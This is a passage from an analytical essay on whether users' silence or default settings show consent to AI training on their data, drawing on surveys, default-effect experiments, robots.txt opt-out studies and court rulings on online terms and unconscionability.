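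The following month, the privacy group noyb had the Gallup Institute survey 1,000 people in Germany who used Facebook or Instagram at least monthly. noyb's *Meta KI-Training* (2025) reports that 7 per cent wanted the two services to use their data for AI training, 66 per cent did not want it, and 27 per cent did not care.

The survey didn't ask who had objected. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that one opponent in ten objected and nobody else did. Of every 100 users:

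| | All users | Objected | Stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the training | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Don't care | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Oppose it | 66 | 6.6 | 59.4 |
| Total | 100 | 6.6 | 93.4 |

Of the 93.4 users in every 100 who stayed silent, 59.4 are opponents, or 63.6 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, because 90 per cent of opponents stayed silent, compared with 100 per cent of other users. An analyst who knew only that a user had not objected should therefore slightly lower the estimated chance that she opposes the training, from 66 per cent to 63.6 per cent. An objection would be much stronger evidence, since on this assumption only opponents object.

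The result depends on how many opponents object. If half of them did, opponents would still make up 49 per cent of the silent users. About 94 per cent would have to object before opponents fell to a tenth of the silent users. The one-in-ten objection rate is a guess, but there is some reason to think the true rate is low. Only 14 per cent of the people Kwesi and colleagues asked said they had used a training opt-out. If the same share of Meta's users had objected, and all of them were opponents, about 60 per cent of the silent users would still be opponents.

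The survey's sponsor, noyb, is partisan. By the time it published the results (noyb, 2025), it had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action. It also had a legal reason to run the survey, because Meta's case rested partly on what users could reasonably expect. Gallup asked respondents for their opinion last, after showing them Meta's notices and asking whether they remembered seeing them, which may have annoyed some respondents. The question was about "my data" in general, so some may have been thinking of private messages rather than the public posts that Meta said it would use.

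These problems could have inflated the 66 per cent, but they make little difference to the test. If only 40 per cent of users opposed the training and one in ten of those opponents objected, 37.5 per cent of the silent users would still be opponents, so the analyst could have learned almost nothing about users' preferences from their silence.

The wording matters more for what "oppose" means. Ben dislikes training but would rather accept it than give up his chatbot. He would have ticked "do not want", even though he wouldn't leave Facebook over the issue. The survey measured what people think of the training on its own, which can't be inferred from their accepting terms that bundle it with a service. But it didn't ask what they would give up to avoid the training.

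It also covered Meta's notices. Of the 665 Instagram users, 40 per cent said they had seen and read the notification in the app. According to noyb, it appeared among hundreds of others about likes and new followers. Of the 852 Facebook users, 39 per cent said they had seen and read an email whose subject line began "Learn how we'll use your information". The email was remembered by 21 per cent of Facebook users aged 16 to 30, compared with 48 per cent of those over 60.

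Yet 73 per cent of all respondents had heard that Meta was training on users' data. noyb attributes the difference to the press and public debate. The figure comes from a month when the subject was in the news, and chatbot users may know less. Still, it shows that many people learn about training without reading the company's notice, so ignorance can't fully explain why users didn't object. Some of those who knew presumably didn't mind. Others may have meant to object but never got round to it, or doubted that objecting would work.

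### Separating preferences from defaults

If a default changes some people's choices but not others', an analyst can still learn about their preferences by comparing what people choose under different defaults. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out how much can be learned this way.

Their running example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40 per cent of customers allow this under opt-in and 65 per cent under opt-out. The 40 per cent take the trouble to say yes, so they would presumably also allow it under opt-out, where they have to do nothing. Under opt-out, 35 per cent take the trouble to say no. The remaining 25 per cent go with whichever default the company sets.

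Among the 75 per cent of customers whom the default doesn't move, 40 in 75, or 53 per cent, prefer to share their data. The preferences of the other 25 per cent can't be inferred from their choices. Anywhere from none to all of them might prefer sharing, so the proportion of all customers who prefer it is between 40 and 65 per cent.

This reasoning needs four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change what people prefer.
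- Which default a person gets is unrelated to what she wants, as when researchers assign defaults at random.
- Anyone who would make the same choice under either default prefers what she chooses.
- The default only ever pulls people towards itself. Nobody shares her data just because the company has preset the opposite.

An experiment with gift cards shows how the method works on real choices. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) recruited 349 women entering clothes shops in a mall near Pittsburgh and asked them to fill in a short survey. The 92 per cent who came back to the researchers on leaving the shop received a Visa gift card. The two main cards were worth $10 and $12, and the researchers would link a woman's name to her purchases only if she had the $12 card.

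Some women received the anonymous card and others the tracked one, and all of them could swap for the other card. The two bins of cards were within arm's reach, so swapping took no effort. Both groups were choosing between the same two outcomes, so if the women had a settled view of whether anonymity was worth $2, the starting card should have made no difference to which one they kept.

The card the women started with made a large difference to which one they ended up with. Of the 71 who started with the anonymous card, 37 kept it (52.1 per cent). Of the 62 who started with the tracked card, 6 exchanged it for the anonymous one (9.7 per cent). Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because when another group chose between a $12 anonymous card and a $10 tracked one, 95.7 per cent took the anonymous card, which was the better offer.

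On Goldin and Reck's assumptions, the shoppers divide into three groups:

| What the shopper would do | Share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Take the anonymous card from either starting point | 9.7% | Gave up $2 to get it |
| Take the tracked card from either starting point | 47.9% | Gave up anonymity for $2 |
| Keep whichever card she was holding | 42.4% | The remainder |

The share of shoppers who really valued their anonymity at more than $2 therefore lies between 9.7 and 52.1 per cent. That range is wide, but if the assumptions hold, it rules out a share as high as two-thirds or one of practically zero.

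The last assumption narrows the bounds considerably. If some shoppers wanted whichever card they had not been given, Goldin and Reck's wider bounds would apply. The upper bound would be the sum of the two percentages, 61.8, and the lower bound would be zero.

Acquisti and colleagues also let some women choose between the cards without first giving them one. The anonymous card was chosen by 42.2 per cent when the description listed it first and 26.7 per cent when it came second. Treating the order as a kind of default would narrow the range to these two figures. The difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that outside influence affected the choice even when women started without a card.

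Acquisti and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion. They ask which of the two conflicting valuations is the true one, and suspect that people partly make up their valuations of privacy as they go along. If holding an anonymous card makes a shopper value anonymity more, then the first assumption fails and there is no single preference between the bounds. That may well be true of the 42 per cent, but it is less plausible for the women who swapped, because they gave up the card they were holding despite any attachment they felt to it.

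Nobody outside Anthropic can apply even this rough method to its 2025 pop-up, because there is no comparison with a switch preset to "Off". Suppose, using the same invented figure as before, that 90 per cent of users left the switch on. At least 10 per cent then preferred not to take part, but the share who preferred training could be anything from zero to 90 per cent. Showing a random half of users a switch preset to "Off" would narrow that range. This would not be hard to arrange, since software companies run such comparisons to test button colours.

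Users who changed the switch also can't be assumed to be typical. Goldin and Reck note that if changing a default takes effort, people do it when the outcome matters enough to them. Suppose most opponents of training feel strongly about it, while most supporters only mildly welcome it. Many opponents would then opt out where training is the default, but few supporters would opt in where it isn't, so the people who changed the switch would be more opposed to training than users in general. When Goldin and Reck applied their method to enrolment in a company pension plan, they found a strong relationship between employees' sensitivity to the default and whether they preferred to enrol.

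### Experiments on privacy defaults

In the best-known experiment on privacy defaults, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 members of an online panel a fairly trivial question, whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. When people had to tick a box saying "Notify me" to agree, 48.2 per cent did. When they had to tick a box saying "Do NOT notify me" to refuse, 96.3 per cent agreed by leaving it empty.

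The two boxes differ in both wording and default, so Johnson and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate these effects. They asked 235 people to choose "yes" or "no", sometimes with an answer already selected.

| Share who agreed to be notified | Preset to refuse | Nothing preset | Preset to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me about more health surveys" | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% |

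The wording and the default both affected people's choices, and the default had the larger effect. People with more education or internet experience were just as easily swayed.

The middle column shows that with nothing preset, people agreed almost as often as when the researchers had preset agreement. The default of "no" therefore seems to have understated how many in this group were willing, which suggests that opt-in choices can misrepresent preferences too. These people had just volunteered for a health survey, and Johnson and colleagues caution against assuming that the same would hold for privacy in general.

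The result has not held up well. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the second experiment with 1,920 Americans, using a plan registered in advance, and found no evidence of a default effect. They did find that people agreed more often when the wording was positive. They also reproduced a well-known default effect on organ donation with the same participants, so the sample was not simply unaffected by defaults.

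A plausible reason is that Chandrashekar and colleagues recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who are paid to answer surveys and probably know whether they want to hear about more of them. Johnson's panel members may have had no firm view. If so, defaults matter most when people have not made up their minds, and many chatbot users seem undecided about AI training. But the failed replication also means that the jump from 48 to 96 per cent can't be treated as the usual effect of switching from opt-in to opt-out.

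Other experiments come closer to a real disclosure. In *Reconsidering privacy choices*, an online study available from the US Federal Trade Commission's website, participants decided whether to "log in", which would link sensitive answers to their personal information. More of them logged in when that was the default than when the default was to stay logged out or when they had to make an active choice. The default's effect grew stronger with repetition, although the researchers had expected people to resist it better after meeting it several times.

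Cookie banners, which ask website visitors for permission to track them, let researchers study consent among people who don't know they are in a study. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reported field experiments in which preselected options, nudging and even the position of the notice on the screen changed how visitors responded. Moving the notice presumably changed their responses without changing their views on tracking.

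*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) cites other researchers' finding that some banners register consent before the visitor has chosen anything. The likelihood ratio for those records is exactly 1, because supporters and opponents produce the same entry by opening the page.

People's views about tracking are often mixed as well as weak. Willis observes in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* that most consumers oppose tracking but also want many of the benefits it can provide. Such a consumer could accept either setting and still get some of what she wants, so a default can easily determine which one she ends up with.

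### When a platform refuses for its customers

Defaults can also record refusals that nobody decided on. EU copyright law lets AI developers copy lawfully accessible web pages unless the rightholder has objected in a machine-readable form, so many websites now carry such an objection, usually as a line in robots.txt. Lawenda, a researcher at the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center in Poland, wanted to know who had added these objections.

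In October 2026 Lawenda collected the relevant files from 3,445,751 websites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian or German addresses. Only 45,837 of the sites opted out of AI training. The share was lowest among German sites, at 0.70 per cent, and highest among Czech sites, at 3.82 per cent. Lawenda then compared the files with the templates that shop platforms and hosting companies supply.

| Platform or service | Opt-out setting | Share of its sites that opt out |
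|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, shops in Poland | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, shops in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off unless the owner turns it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Off unless the owner turns it on | 0.19% |

A single Shoptet template accounted for 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs. The Czech opt-out rate was over five times the German one, but without the template it would be 0.84 per cent, so the gap is weak evidence that Czech site owners were more hostile to AI training. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that the opt-out line had appeared on 23 of them between captures in August and September 2026, which fits a single update by the platform. When Lawenda opened a trial shop in November, the refusal was already selected.

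Within a few weeks, thousands of small shops were signaling that they refused AI training, though many of their owners may never have heard of the signal. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", meaning a signal that a platform sets on its users' behalf. Unlike the chatbot companies' defaults, this one refuses training, but it is weak evidence of what people want for the same reason, since the users may not have chosen it.

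Shop owners choose their own platforms, so Squarespace customers may differ from Shoptet customers, and the comparison is not a controlled experiment. If the two groups were alike, Goldin and Reck's method would put the share of owners who prefer to opt out anywhere from about 2 per cent to 60 per cent or more. Lawenda had no information about what the owners wanted and suggests asking them.

A defender of click-through consent could fairly say that if leaving Anthropic's switch on doesn't show that a user wants training, then leaving Shoptet's setting alone doesn't show that a shopkeeper objects to it. That is right about preferences, but it doesn't make the two records equal as permissions. A person who has never thought about lending her bicycle hasn't refused, but that doesn't entitle anyone to take it. If AI training needs a person's consent, a company doesn't have it when the person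 hasn't made a decision. Under the copyright rule that Lawenda studied, developers may copy unless the owner objects, so it matters a great deal whether a platform's default counts as the owner's objection. Lawenda notes that this is legally open.

### Asking people directly

A company can avoid much of this trouble by asking a question with no preselected answer. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. In early 2026, researchers asked such a question of people who had just used a chatbot, and most said yes.

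For *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming Swiss referendums. Residents of Switzerland asked it two or three questions. The researchers then invited them to donate their anonymised conversation to help train an open-source AI model, with one button to donate and one to decline. Of 205 participants, 188 (91.7 per cent) agreed.

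Some participants also saw a label summarising where the model came from and how it protected privacy. Some had to fill in a panel of settings before deciding. Neither measurably changed the donation rate, which was between 90.0 and 93.3 per cent in every group.

The Swiss study and the one in which 7 per cent of German users wanted Meta to use their data asked about very different things, so their results need not conflict. The Swiss participants were deciding about a couple of anonymised questions for a project that presented itself as academic and non-commercial, while the German users were thinking about a social media account and one of the world's largest companies. The Swiss also only had to agree, whereas the Germans had to say they wanted their data used. Some of the 27 per cent of German users who didn't care would probably have agreed if Meta had asked.

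The Swiss figure is also probably too high. About half the participants came from LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts. Wildemann and Ambach excluded another 79 people who started but didn't finish. If all of them had refused, the rate would have been about 66 per cent. The donation was also simulated, although participants learned this only afterwards.

Even so, a "yes" here is better evidence of what people wanted than a "yes" on Anthropic's pop-up. Participants had to pick a button, and 120 of them explained what had mattered most to them. They commonly said they wanted to improve the AI, support democracy or help research. In about a sixth of the answers, participants said the data were not personal.

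Of the 102 people who saw the settings panel, 67.6 per cent limited the use of their data to academic research and 59.8 per cent wanted it deleted once the research ended. With a single yes-or-no button, the same people would have looked like unconditional donors. A chatbot company that trains commercial models could not cite them as supporters, even though nearly all of them gave data for AI training.

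The study therefore counts against the popular claims that people dislike AI training as such and that hardly anyone would agree if companies asked. But it doesn't show that users would agree to what OpenAI and Anthropic do, because who would get the data and for what purpose seem to have mattered more to people than the design of the screen.

### Taking the default as advice

People who follow a default may still be making a choice. Johnson and colleagues suggest that they may take the preset answer as the questioner's recommendation. Someone who joins a new employer and is automatically enrolled in the pension plan may reasonably think that the firm has looked into it and that most people benefit. If she stays in the plan for that reason, she has decided to trust the firm's judgment rather than study pensions herself.

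If people treat the default as a recommendation, changing their answer when the default changes is no more irrational than choosing hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. Goldin and Reck use that example to show the limits of their method, which covers only features of a choice that are irrelevant to what the person prefers. A recommendation can be relevant because it gives the person information about the options.

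This is a good argument against the view that defaults always manipulate. It fits Shoptet's customers rather well, because they pay the platform to handle technical matters and the platform has some reason to look after their interests. A shopkeeper who knew about the AI setting and didn't change it might be sensibly leaving the decision to the platform.

The idea that people take defaults as advice fits chatbots less well. A user can only take a default as advice if she knows it is there, and many of the people Kwesi and colleagues studied had never considered it. The company giving the advice also benefits when she follows it. And OpenAI's defaults would be strange advice, since training is on by default for individuals but not for businesses.

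*Reconsidering privacy choices* doesn't support the advice theory either. People usually need less advice about a decision they have already faced several times, but in that study the default's influence grew with repetition, which looks more like habit. The advice theory also doesn't easily explain the gift card results, since it is hard to see what a shopper could learn about her privacy from which card a researcher handed her.

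Suppose a user sees the switch and leaves training on because she trusts Anthropic. She has made a real decision, and her consent may be valid, but she would have left the switch off if Anthropic had set it that way. Her setting shows that she trusts the company's judgement about training, not that she has reached the same judgement herself. If Anthropic counted her among the users who favour training, it would be treating its own recommendation as her opinion.

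### Whose chats and ratings remain

Refusals also change the data a company trains its model on. If some kinds of people opt out more than others, their chats and ratings are underrepresented, which researchers call selection bias.

The German survey gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. In it, 76 per cent of women and 55 per cent of men opposed Meta's AI training, while 4 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men wanted it. The table applies these figures to invented scenarios to estimate how many women would remain in the training data if male and female opponents were equally likely to act.

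| Who acts | Users whose data remain | Women among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 51% |
| One opponent in ten objects | 93% | 50% |
| Half of opponents object | 67% | 47% |
| Every opponent objects | 34% | 36% |
| Opt-in, and only those who want training join | 7% | 29% |

When few of the users who object opt out, the data stay representative, but staying in is almost no evidence of support. If everyone acted on their preference, the company would know that the remaining users don't object, but they would no longer be typical of its users. A company can therefore reasonably prefer opt-out because it produces a better sample. That reason concerns data quality, though, and it holds only because many people who would rather not take part don't say so.

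In the Swiss study, older people were also less likely to donate, and people with more education were more likely to. The study had only 17 refusals, so these estimates are imprecise, but a chatbot trained on such donations would probably learn more from younger graduates than from retired people who left school early.

A dataset can undercount refusals when refusing keeps people out of it. Lawenda found an example in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers use for training. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it mostly drop out of its records, and a researcher who counts refusals from those records misses many of them. Among Slovak sites, 2.94 per cent of those in the archive's lists opted out of AI training, compared with 4.30 per cent in a random sample from the national register of domain names. The rate in the lists was about a third lower.

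The sites that opt out are also disproportionately popular. In the five countries, sites on a list of popular websites were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to opt out as other sites. Nearly a third of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000 opted out. A model trained on the remaining sites therefore gets a smaller share of its data from the sites that most people visit.

The pattern is more complicated with chatbots, because OpenAI and Anthropic may still train on conversations that opted-out users have rated, though not on their other conversations. The rated conversations may well be unusually good or bad. OpenAI also excludes business accounts by default, which removes a good deal of professional work for reasons unrelated to the employees' preferences.

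Who opts out matters little if those people like the same answers as everyone else. A user who worries about privacy probably wants the same things from a pancake recipe as one who doesn't. But when she asks about her sister's illness, she might prefer a chatbot that requests fewer personal details. The scores a developer fits with the Bradley-Terry model reflect the preferences of the people who supplied the comparisons, so if users like her have opted out, their preferences count for less.

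A company could try to correct this by giving extra weight to the groups that opt out most, such as older users. Goldin and Reck discuss a similar adjustment, which assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have similar preferences. That assumption is doubtful here because two women of the same age and education may feel differently about privacy, and that difference may be why one of them opted out.

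The ratings also wouldn't show what was missing. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, from 49 per cent, but people meant different things by it, and some wanted the safety restrictions that others rejected. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a choice between two answers doesn't record why the person made it or how strongly they feel. A developer looking at such choices can't tell whether anyone picked an answer because it was more discreet, let alone how many people who would have done so had opted out.

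A company could find out by asking a random sample of its users, including those who have opted out, to rate some answers for research only, though some would refuse that too.

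## When courts refuse to enforce what users accepted

American judges ask whether a user and a company made an agreement and, if so, whether a term in it is too unfair to enforce. They rarely ask whether the user wanted the term. Under the doctrine of unconscionability, a court can refuse to enforce a term because of how the parties came to agree on it and how harsh it is.

Most of the cases concern arbitration clauses because, when a customer sues, the company asks the judge to send the case to a private arbitrator. The judge must first decide whether the customer accepted the clause and whether it is enforceable.

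### What counts as agreeing

In the leading early case, the Second Circuit's *Specht v. Netscape Commc'ns Corp* (2002), users of a free program called SmartDownload alleged that it secretly sent Netscape a record of the files they downloaded. Netscape replied that they had agreed to arbitrate such disputes.

Netscape's page had a "Download" button at or near the bottom of the screen. An invitation to review the licence was on the next screen down, visible only to people who scrolled. Sonia Sotomayor, then an appeals judge, held that downloading the program did not amount to accepting the licence. She applied an objective standard, which considers what a person said and did and the setting, not private thoughts. Under that standard, someone who signs a contract without reading it is normally bound, but clicking a button communicates agreement only if the company has made clear that clicking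 means agreeing. She distinguished *ProCD*, where the licence had appeared every time Zeidenberg ran the software.

The same users had also installed Netscape's browser, which showed its licence in a scrolling box and would not install until they clicked "Yes". The court therefore treated them as having expressly agreed to that licence. The two licences were identical except for the product names, so the users had accepted one and not the other because of how Netscape presented each licence.

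In the Ninth Circuit's *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble Inc.* (2014), the link to the terms was easier to see. Kevin Nguyen had ordered two heavily discounted tablets online from Barnes & Noble, which cancelled his order the next day. Every checkout page had a green, underlined "Terms of Use" link in the bottom left corner, close to the buttons he had to press. The court held that this was not enough to bind him to the terms, because nothing on the site told him that buying a tablet meant accepting them. Barnes & Noble pointed out that Nguyen's own website had similar terms, but the judges thought this irrelevant. They said website owners were responsible for telling people about their terms, but that the outcome might have been different if Nguyen had actually known about them.

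Many sites now use what courts call a sign-in wrap, which falls between clickwrap and browsewrap. The sign-up screen has a link to the terms and a notice that continuing means accepting them, but users don't have to open them. Under California law, the company must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something that unambiguously shows agreement.

Judges can disagree about which agreements to enforce. In the Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), Katherine Chabolla had bought a trial subscription to gym classes in January 2020, going through three screens that mentioned the terms in small grey type with blue links. ClassPass paused its charges during the pandemic, and she sued after it resumed them.

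| What she entered | Notice | Button she pressed | Why the majority thought it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Clicking "Continue" or "Sign up with Facebook" means agreeing | "Continue" | The notice was below a Facebook button she had no reason to use |
| Name | "By signing up you agree" | "Continue" | No button on the screen said "sign up" |
| Card details | "I agree" | "Redeem now" | Nothing explained that pressing the button meant agreeing |

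Two of the three judges held that she had not agreed to arbitrate. Judge Bybee dissented, saying she had received three clear notices and clicked three times. He objected that the court had approved nearly identical screens before, and that websites could now be confident their terms would be enforced only if they made users tick a box or scroll through them. He thought that requirement might be good policy, but that legislators should be the ones to adopt it. Within two months, the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, although one judge wrote separately to ask for a "more sensical approach", according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*.

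Bybee has a point about predictability, but his dissent also shows how little the test has to do with what customers think. He and the majority argued about font sizes, the position of a Facebook button and the words "Redeem now", and neither needed to know whether Chabolla minded arbitration.

Law professor Eric Goldman describes a later case in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026). Another ClassPass customer, Blackburn, had signed up through an older screen from 2019. Its link to the terms was bold and underlined, its heading made plain that she was signing up, and she had logged in with her Facebook account. The court held that she was bound by the terms. Both women were resisting ClassPass's terms in court, so they seem to have wanted much the same thing, but they got opposite results because ClassPass had redesigned its sign-up page.

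### Grok's sign-up screen

In August 2026, a federal judge in California applied *Chabolla* to a chatbot. A man named Skaggs, who had asked xAI's chatbot Grok about his finances, health and business projects, alleged that it had disclosed private information. xAI, Elon Musk's company, wanted to move the case to Texas under a clause in its terms. Skaggs argued only that he had never received notice of the clause, not that it was unfair, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*.

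In *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, Goldman describes the two screens xAI relied on. The sign-up page offered four ways to create an account, followed by the line "Already have an account? Sign in". The notice about terms came below that, in light grey on black with white links. The judge reasoned that a new user would stop reading at a line meant for existing customers. On the chat screen, the question box was in the top third, and the notice was at the bottom, below a large empty space. The judge held that neither screen had given Skaggs reasonable notice.

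She did think someone who opens an account and regularly discusses sensitive matters with a chatbot should expect some terms to apply. This helped xAI, but not enough to make up for the layout. Goldman expects xAI to appeal the ruling, since other courts have upheld its terms, but also thinks the problem would be "trivially easy" to fix.

The ruling dealt only with where Skaggs could sue, but by the same reasoning, a company can't rely on terms a user never accepted for permission to train on his chats. People who use ChatGPT without an account are in a similar position to someone on Grok's chat screen, and whether OpenAI's terms bind them would depend on what they saw. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up would probably pass the test easily, since it had a heading about updated terms and a large "Accept" button. It would pass even for users who never noticed the training switch, because a court would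 ask whether they had notice of the terms as a whole.

Users can also have notice of terms without knowing what they contain. Marotta-Wurgler found that at least 98 per cent of buyers who clicked "I agree" had not opened the licence. A court would still treat nearly all of them as having agreed to it.

### When a term is too unfair to enforce

Even if there was an agreement, a customer can argue that a term is unconscionable. California courts divide this question into a procedural part and a substantive part. For the procedural part, judges examine how the agreement was made. They look for surprise, such as a term hidden in a long form, and for oppression, meaning that one side had much more power and the other had no real choice. For the substantive part, they ask whether the term itself is too harsh or one-sided.

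A customer needs to show both, but not to the same degree. Under what lawyers call the sliding scale, the harsher the term, the less evidence of surprise or pressure the customer needs. A court can refuse to enforce a less harsh term if the company surprised customers with it and they had no alternative. If either part is missing, the defence fails. A court would probably enforce a harsh term that the company explained clearly to a customer with plenty of alternatives, even if he disliked it.

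The modern doctrine draws heavily on *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965). Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on instalments from a shop in Washington, D.C., over about five years. The contract spread each payment across everything she had bought, so she would own none of it until she had paid for all of it. When she fell behind after buying a stereo for about $515, the shop tried to take back the earlier purchases too. The shop knew that she was supporting seven children on $218 a month. The appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce a term if the buyer had no meaningful choice and the term unreasonably favoured the seller. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether this clause met that test.

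A federal court applied the same doctrine to an online service in *Comb v. PayPal* (2002). Customers sued the payment company over how it had handled their money, including by freezing accounts. PayPal's terms required each customer to arbitrate separately in Santa Clara County, California, while allowing PayPal to hold disputed funds. The average transaction was about $55. The court refused to enforce the arbitration clause because its costs, location and ban on joining claims made it impractical for customers to pursue such small sums.

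Marc Bragg clicked "accept" on the terms of Second Life, an online world run by Linden Research, and owned virtual land there. Linden accused him of acquiring some of it improperly and froze his account. Its terms sent disputes to three arbitrators in San Francisco, at a cost of thousands of dollars, but let Linden act on his account without arbitration. In *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), a federal court in Pennsylvania, applying California law, refused to enforce the arbitration clause because it was both procedurally and substantively unconscionable. Linden had put the clause under the heading "General Provisions" without explaining the costs, and Bragg had no similar alternative because Second Life was unusual in giving users property rights in virtual land.

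In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar result with a somewhat different test. David Heller, who delivered food for Uber in Ontario, had accepted terms in the company's app that required him to arbitrate in the Netherlands and pay about US$14,500 in fees before a case could begin. He earned between C$400 and C$600 a week. The Canadian test requires inequality of bargaining power and a resulting improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly benefits the stronger side. The majority found both, and held that Heller didn't have to show that Uber knew it was taking advantage of him.

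In the three online cases, the companies had designed a dispute procedure that hardly any customer or worker could afford to use. The courts objected because the terms would have made people's legal rights worthless in practice. They would have reached the same conclusion even if a driver had wanted arbitration in Amsterdam.

### Ticketmaster's new arbitrator

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc.* (2024) is a detailed example of the sliding scale. Concertgoers accused Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster of anticompetitive practices. Ticketmaster had changed its terms in July 2021 to send all such claims to New Era, an arbitration company founded the year before. Live Nation and Ticketmaster were New Era's first subscribers.

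The court first had to decide whether the arbitrator or a judge should rule on the arbitration agreement's validity. Ticketmaster's terms gave that decision to the arbitrator, so the court had to examine how New Era's arbitrators would work.

The judges found extreme procedural unfairness. Ticketmaster was the only primary seller for almost all concerts at large venues, so fans who disliked its terms could usually buy tickets only from resellers. It could change the terms without notice, and the changes applied to past purchases. The terms treated a visit to the website as acceptance, and fans often had to go back there to use tickets they already had. New Era's rules were so confusing that Live Nation's own lawyer struggled to explain them to the court.

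The rules were also harsh in several ways:

- New Era alone decided which similar claims to group together. Three of them became test cases: the customers' side chose one, the company chose another, and the arbitrator decided how to pick the third. The decisions in those cases would govern everyone else's, although the other customers couldn't take part and wouldn't hear about a decision until Live Nation used it against them.
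- Customers had no right to obtain evidence from the company. Their closing arguments could be no longer than 15,000 characters, or about five pages. Live Nation's brief on appeal, which dealt only with the preliminary question of arbitration, ran to about 110,000.
- New Era could replace an arbitrator at its own discretion.
- A party could appeal if the arbitrator ordered it to change its conduct, but nobody could appeal if the arbitrator refused to make such an order. In practice, only the companies would benefit.

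The judges struck down both the clause and the whole arbitration agreement. They also declined to remove the worst rules and enforce the rest.

Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit holds that arbitration agreement adopting New Era’s mass arbitration rules* (2024) argues that the decision is flawed, and that it shouldn't worry most businesses anyway because it depends on New Era's unusual rules. The second claim seems largely right about the main holding. But the majority also gave a much broader alternative reason, that California may refuse to enforce bans on class actions in standard contracts when a company has allegedly cheated many customers out of small sums. Judge VanDyke didn't join that reasoning. He would have decided the case on the simpler ground that the Federal Arbitration Act, which requires courts to respect arbitration agreements, doesn't cover this kind of mass arbitration.

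### One-sided terms that survived

Courts often enforce one-sided terms. A year before *Heckman*, the same appeals court sent another group of Ticketmaster customers to arbitration under an earlier version of the terms. Those customers had also clicked through screens saying that they agreed.

In *Sanchez v. Valencia Holding* (2015), the California Supreme Court upheld an arbitration clause in a car sale contract. The clause allowed an appeal if the arbitrator granted an injunction but not if the arbitrator refused one, much like the rule in *Heckman*. The court accepted that a business facing an order to change its conduct may have a legitimate commercial need for extra protection. The *Heckman* court distinguished *Sanchez* because that case involved one buyer and one seller, whereas Ticketmaster could resolve thousands of claims at once and appeal only if it lost.

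The US Supreme Court has also limited when state courts can refuse to enforce terms. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued after being charged about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. California's courts would have refused to enforce AT&T's ban on class actions in a case like this. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act prevented them from doing so, so the ban applied regardless of what the couple thought of it.

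Figures on how often the defence succeeds are old. In a 2004 article on judges' attitudes to arbitration, Susan Randall examined reported decisions from 2002 and 2003. Courts found about half of the challenged arbitration agreements unconscionable, compared with about a quarter of other contracts. Those decisions came before *Concepcion*, so the rate for arbitration clauses may be quite different now. The figures also don't measure what share of terms in ordinary use would fail, because they cover only disputes that produced a published ruling. Most people who dislike a term never sue, and lawyers have little reason to challenge a clause that is obviously fair.

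A company with a training clause can take some comfort from Randall's comparison, because judges have been more willing to strike down clauses that keep disputes out of court than other clauses.

### Easy agreement in return for policing

The American Law Institute tried to set out how the two questions should fit together in its *Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, which its members approved in 2022. A restatement summarises and organises court decisions. Judges don't have to follow it, but they often do. Oren Bar-Gill, Omri Ben-Shahar and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler drafted this one. Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler had done some of the best-known research on people who don't read contracts.

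The drafters proposed letting businesses add standard terms to a contract fairly easily, by giving consumers reasonable notice of the terms and a chance to review them before agreeing to the deal. In return, courts would refuse to enforce unconscionable terms and would hold businesses to what they had led consumers to believe. The drafters thought stricter rules on agreement would mostly produce more clicking, so it made more sense for courts to check the content of the terms.

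Consumer advocates and more than 20 state attorneys general opposed the draft in 2019. They objected that businesses would benefit from it in every contract, while consumers would benefit only if someone sued and won. An arbitration clause with a ban on class actions can make that very unlikely. Some scholars also doubted that the drafters had summarised the law correctly. Gregory Klass, a law professor, reread the decisions behind the drafters' claim that courts generally treat privacy policies as contracts, and found much less support for it than they had.

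Business groups disliked the other half of the bargain. They feared judges would use broad ideas of unfairness to rewrite agreements, making the meaning of contracts hard to predict and raising costs for everyone.

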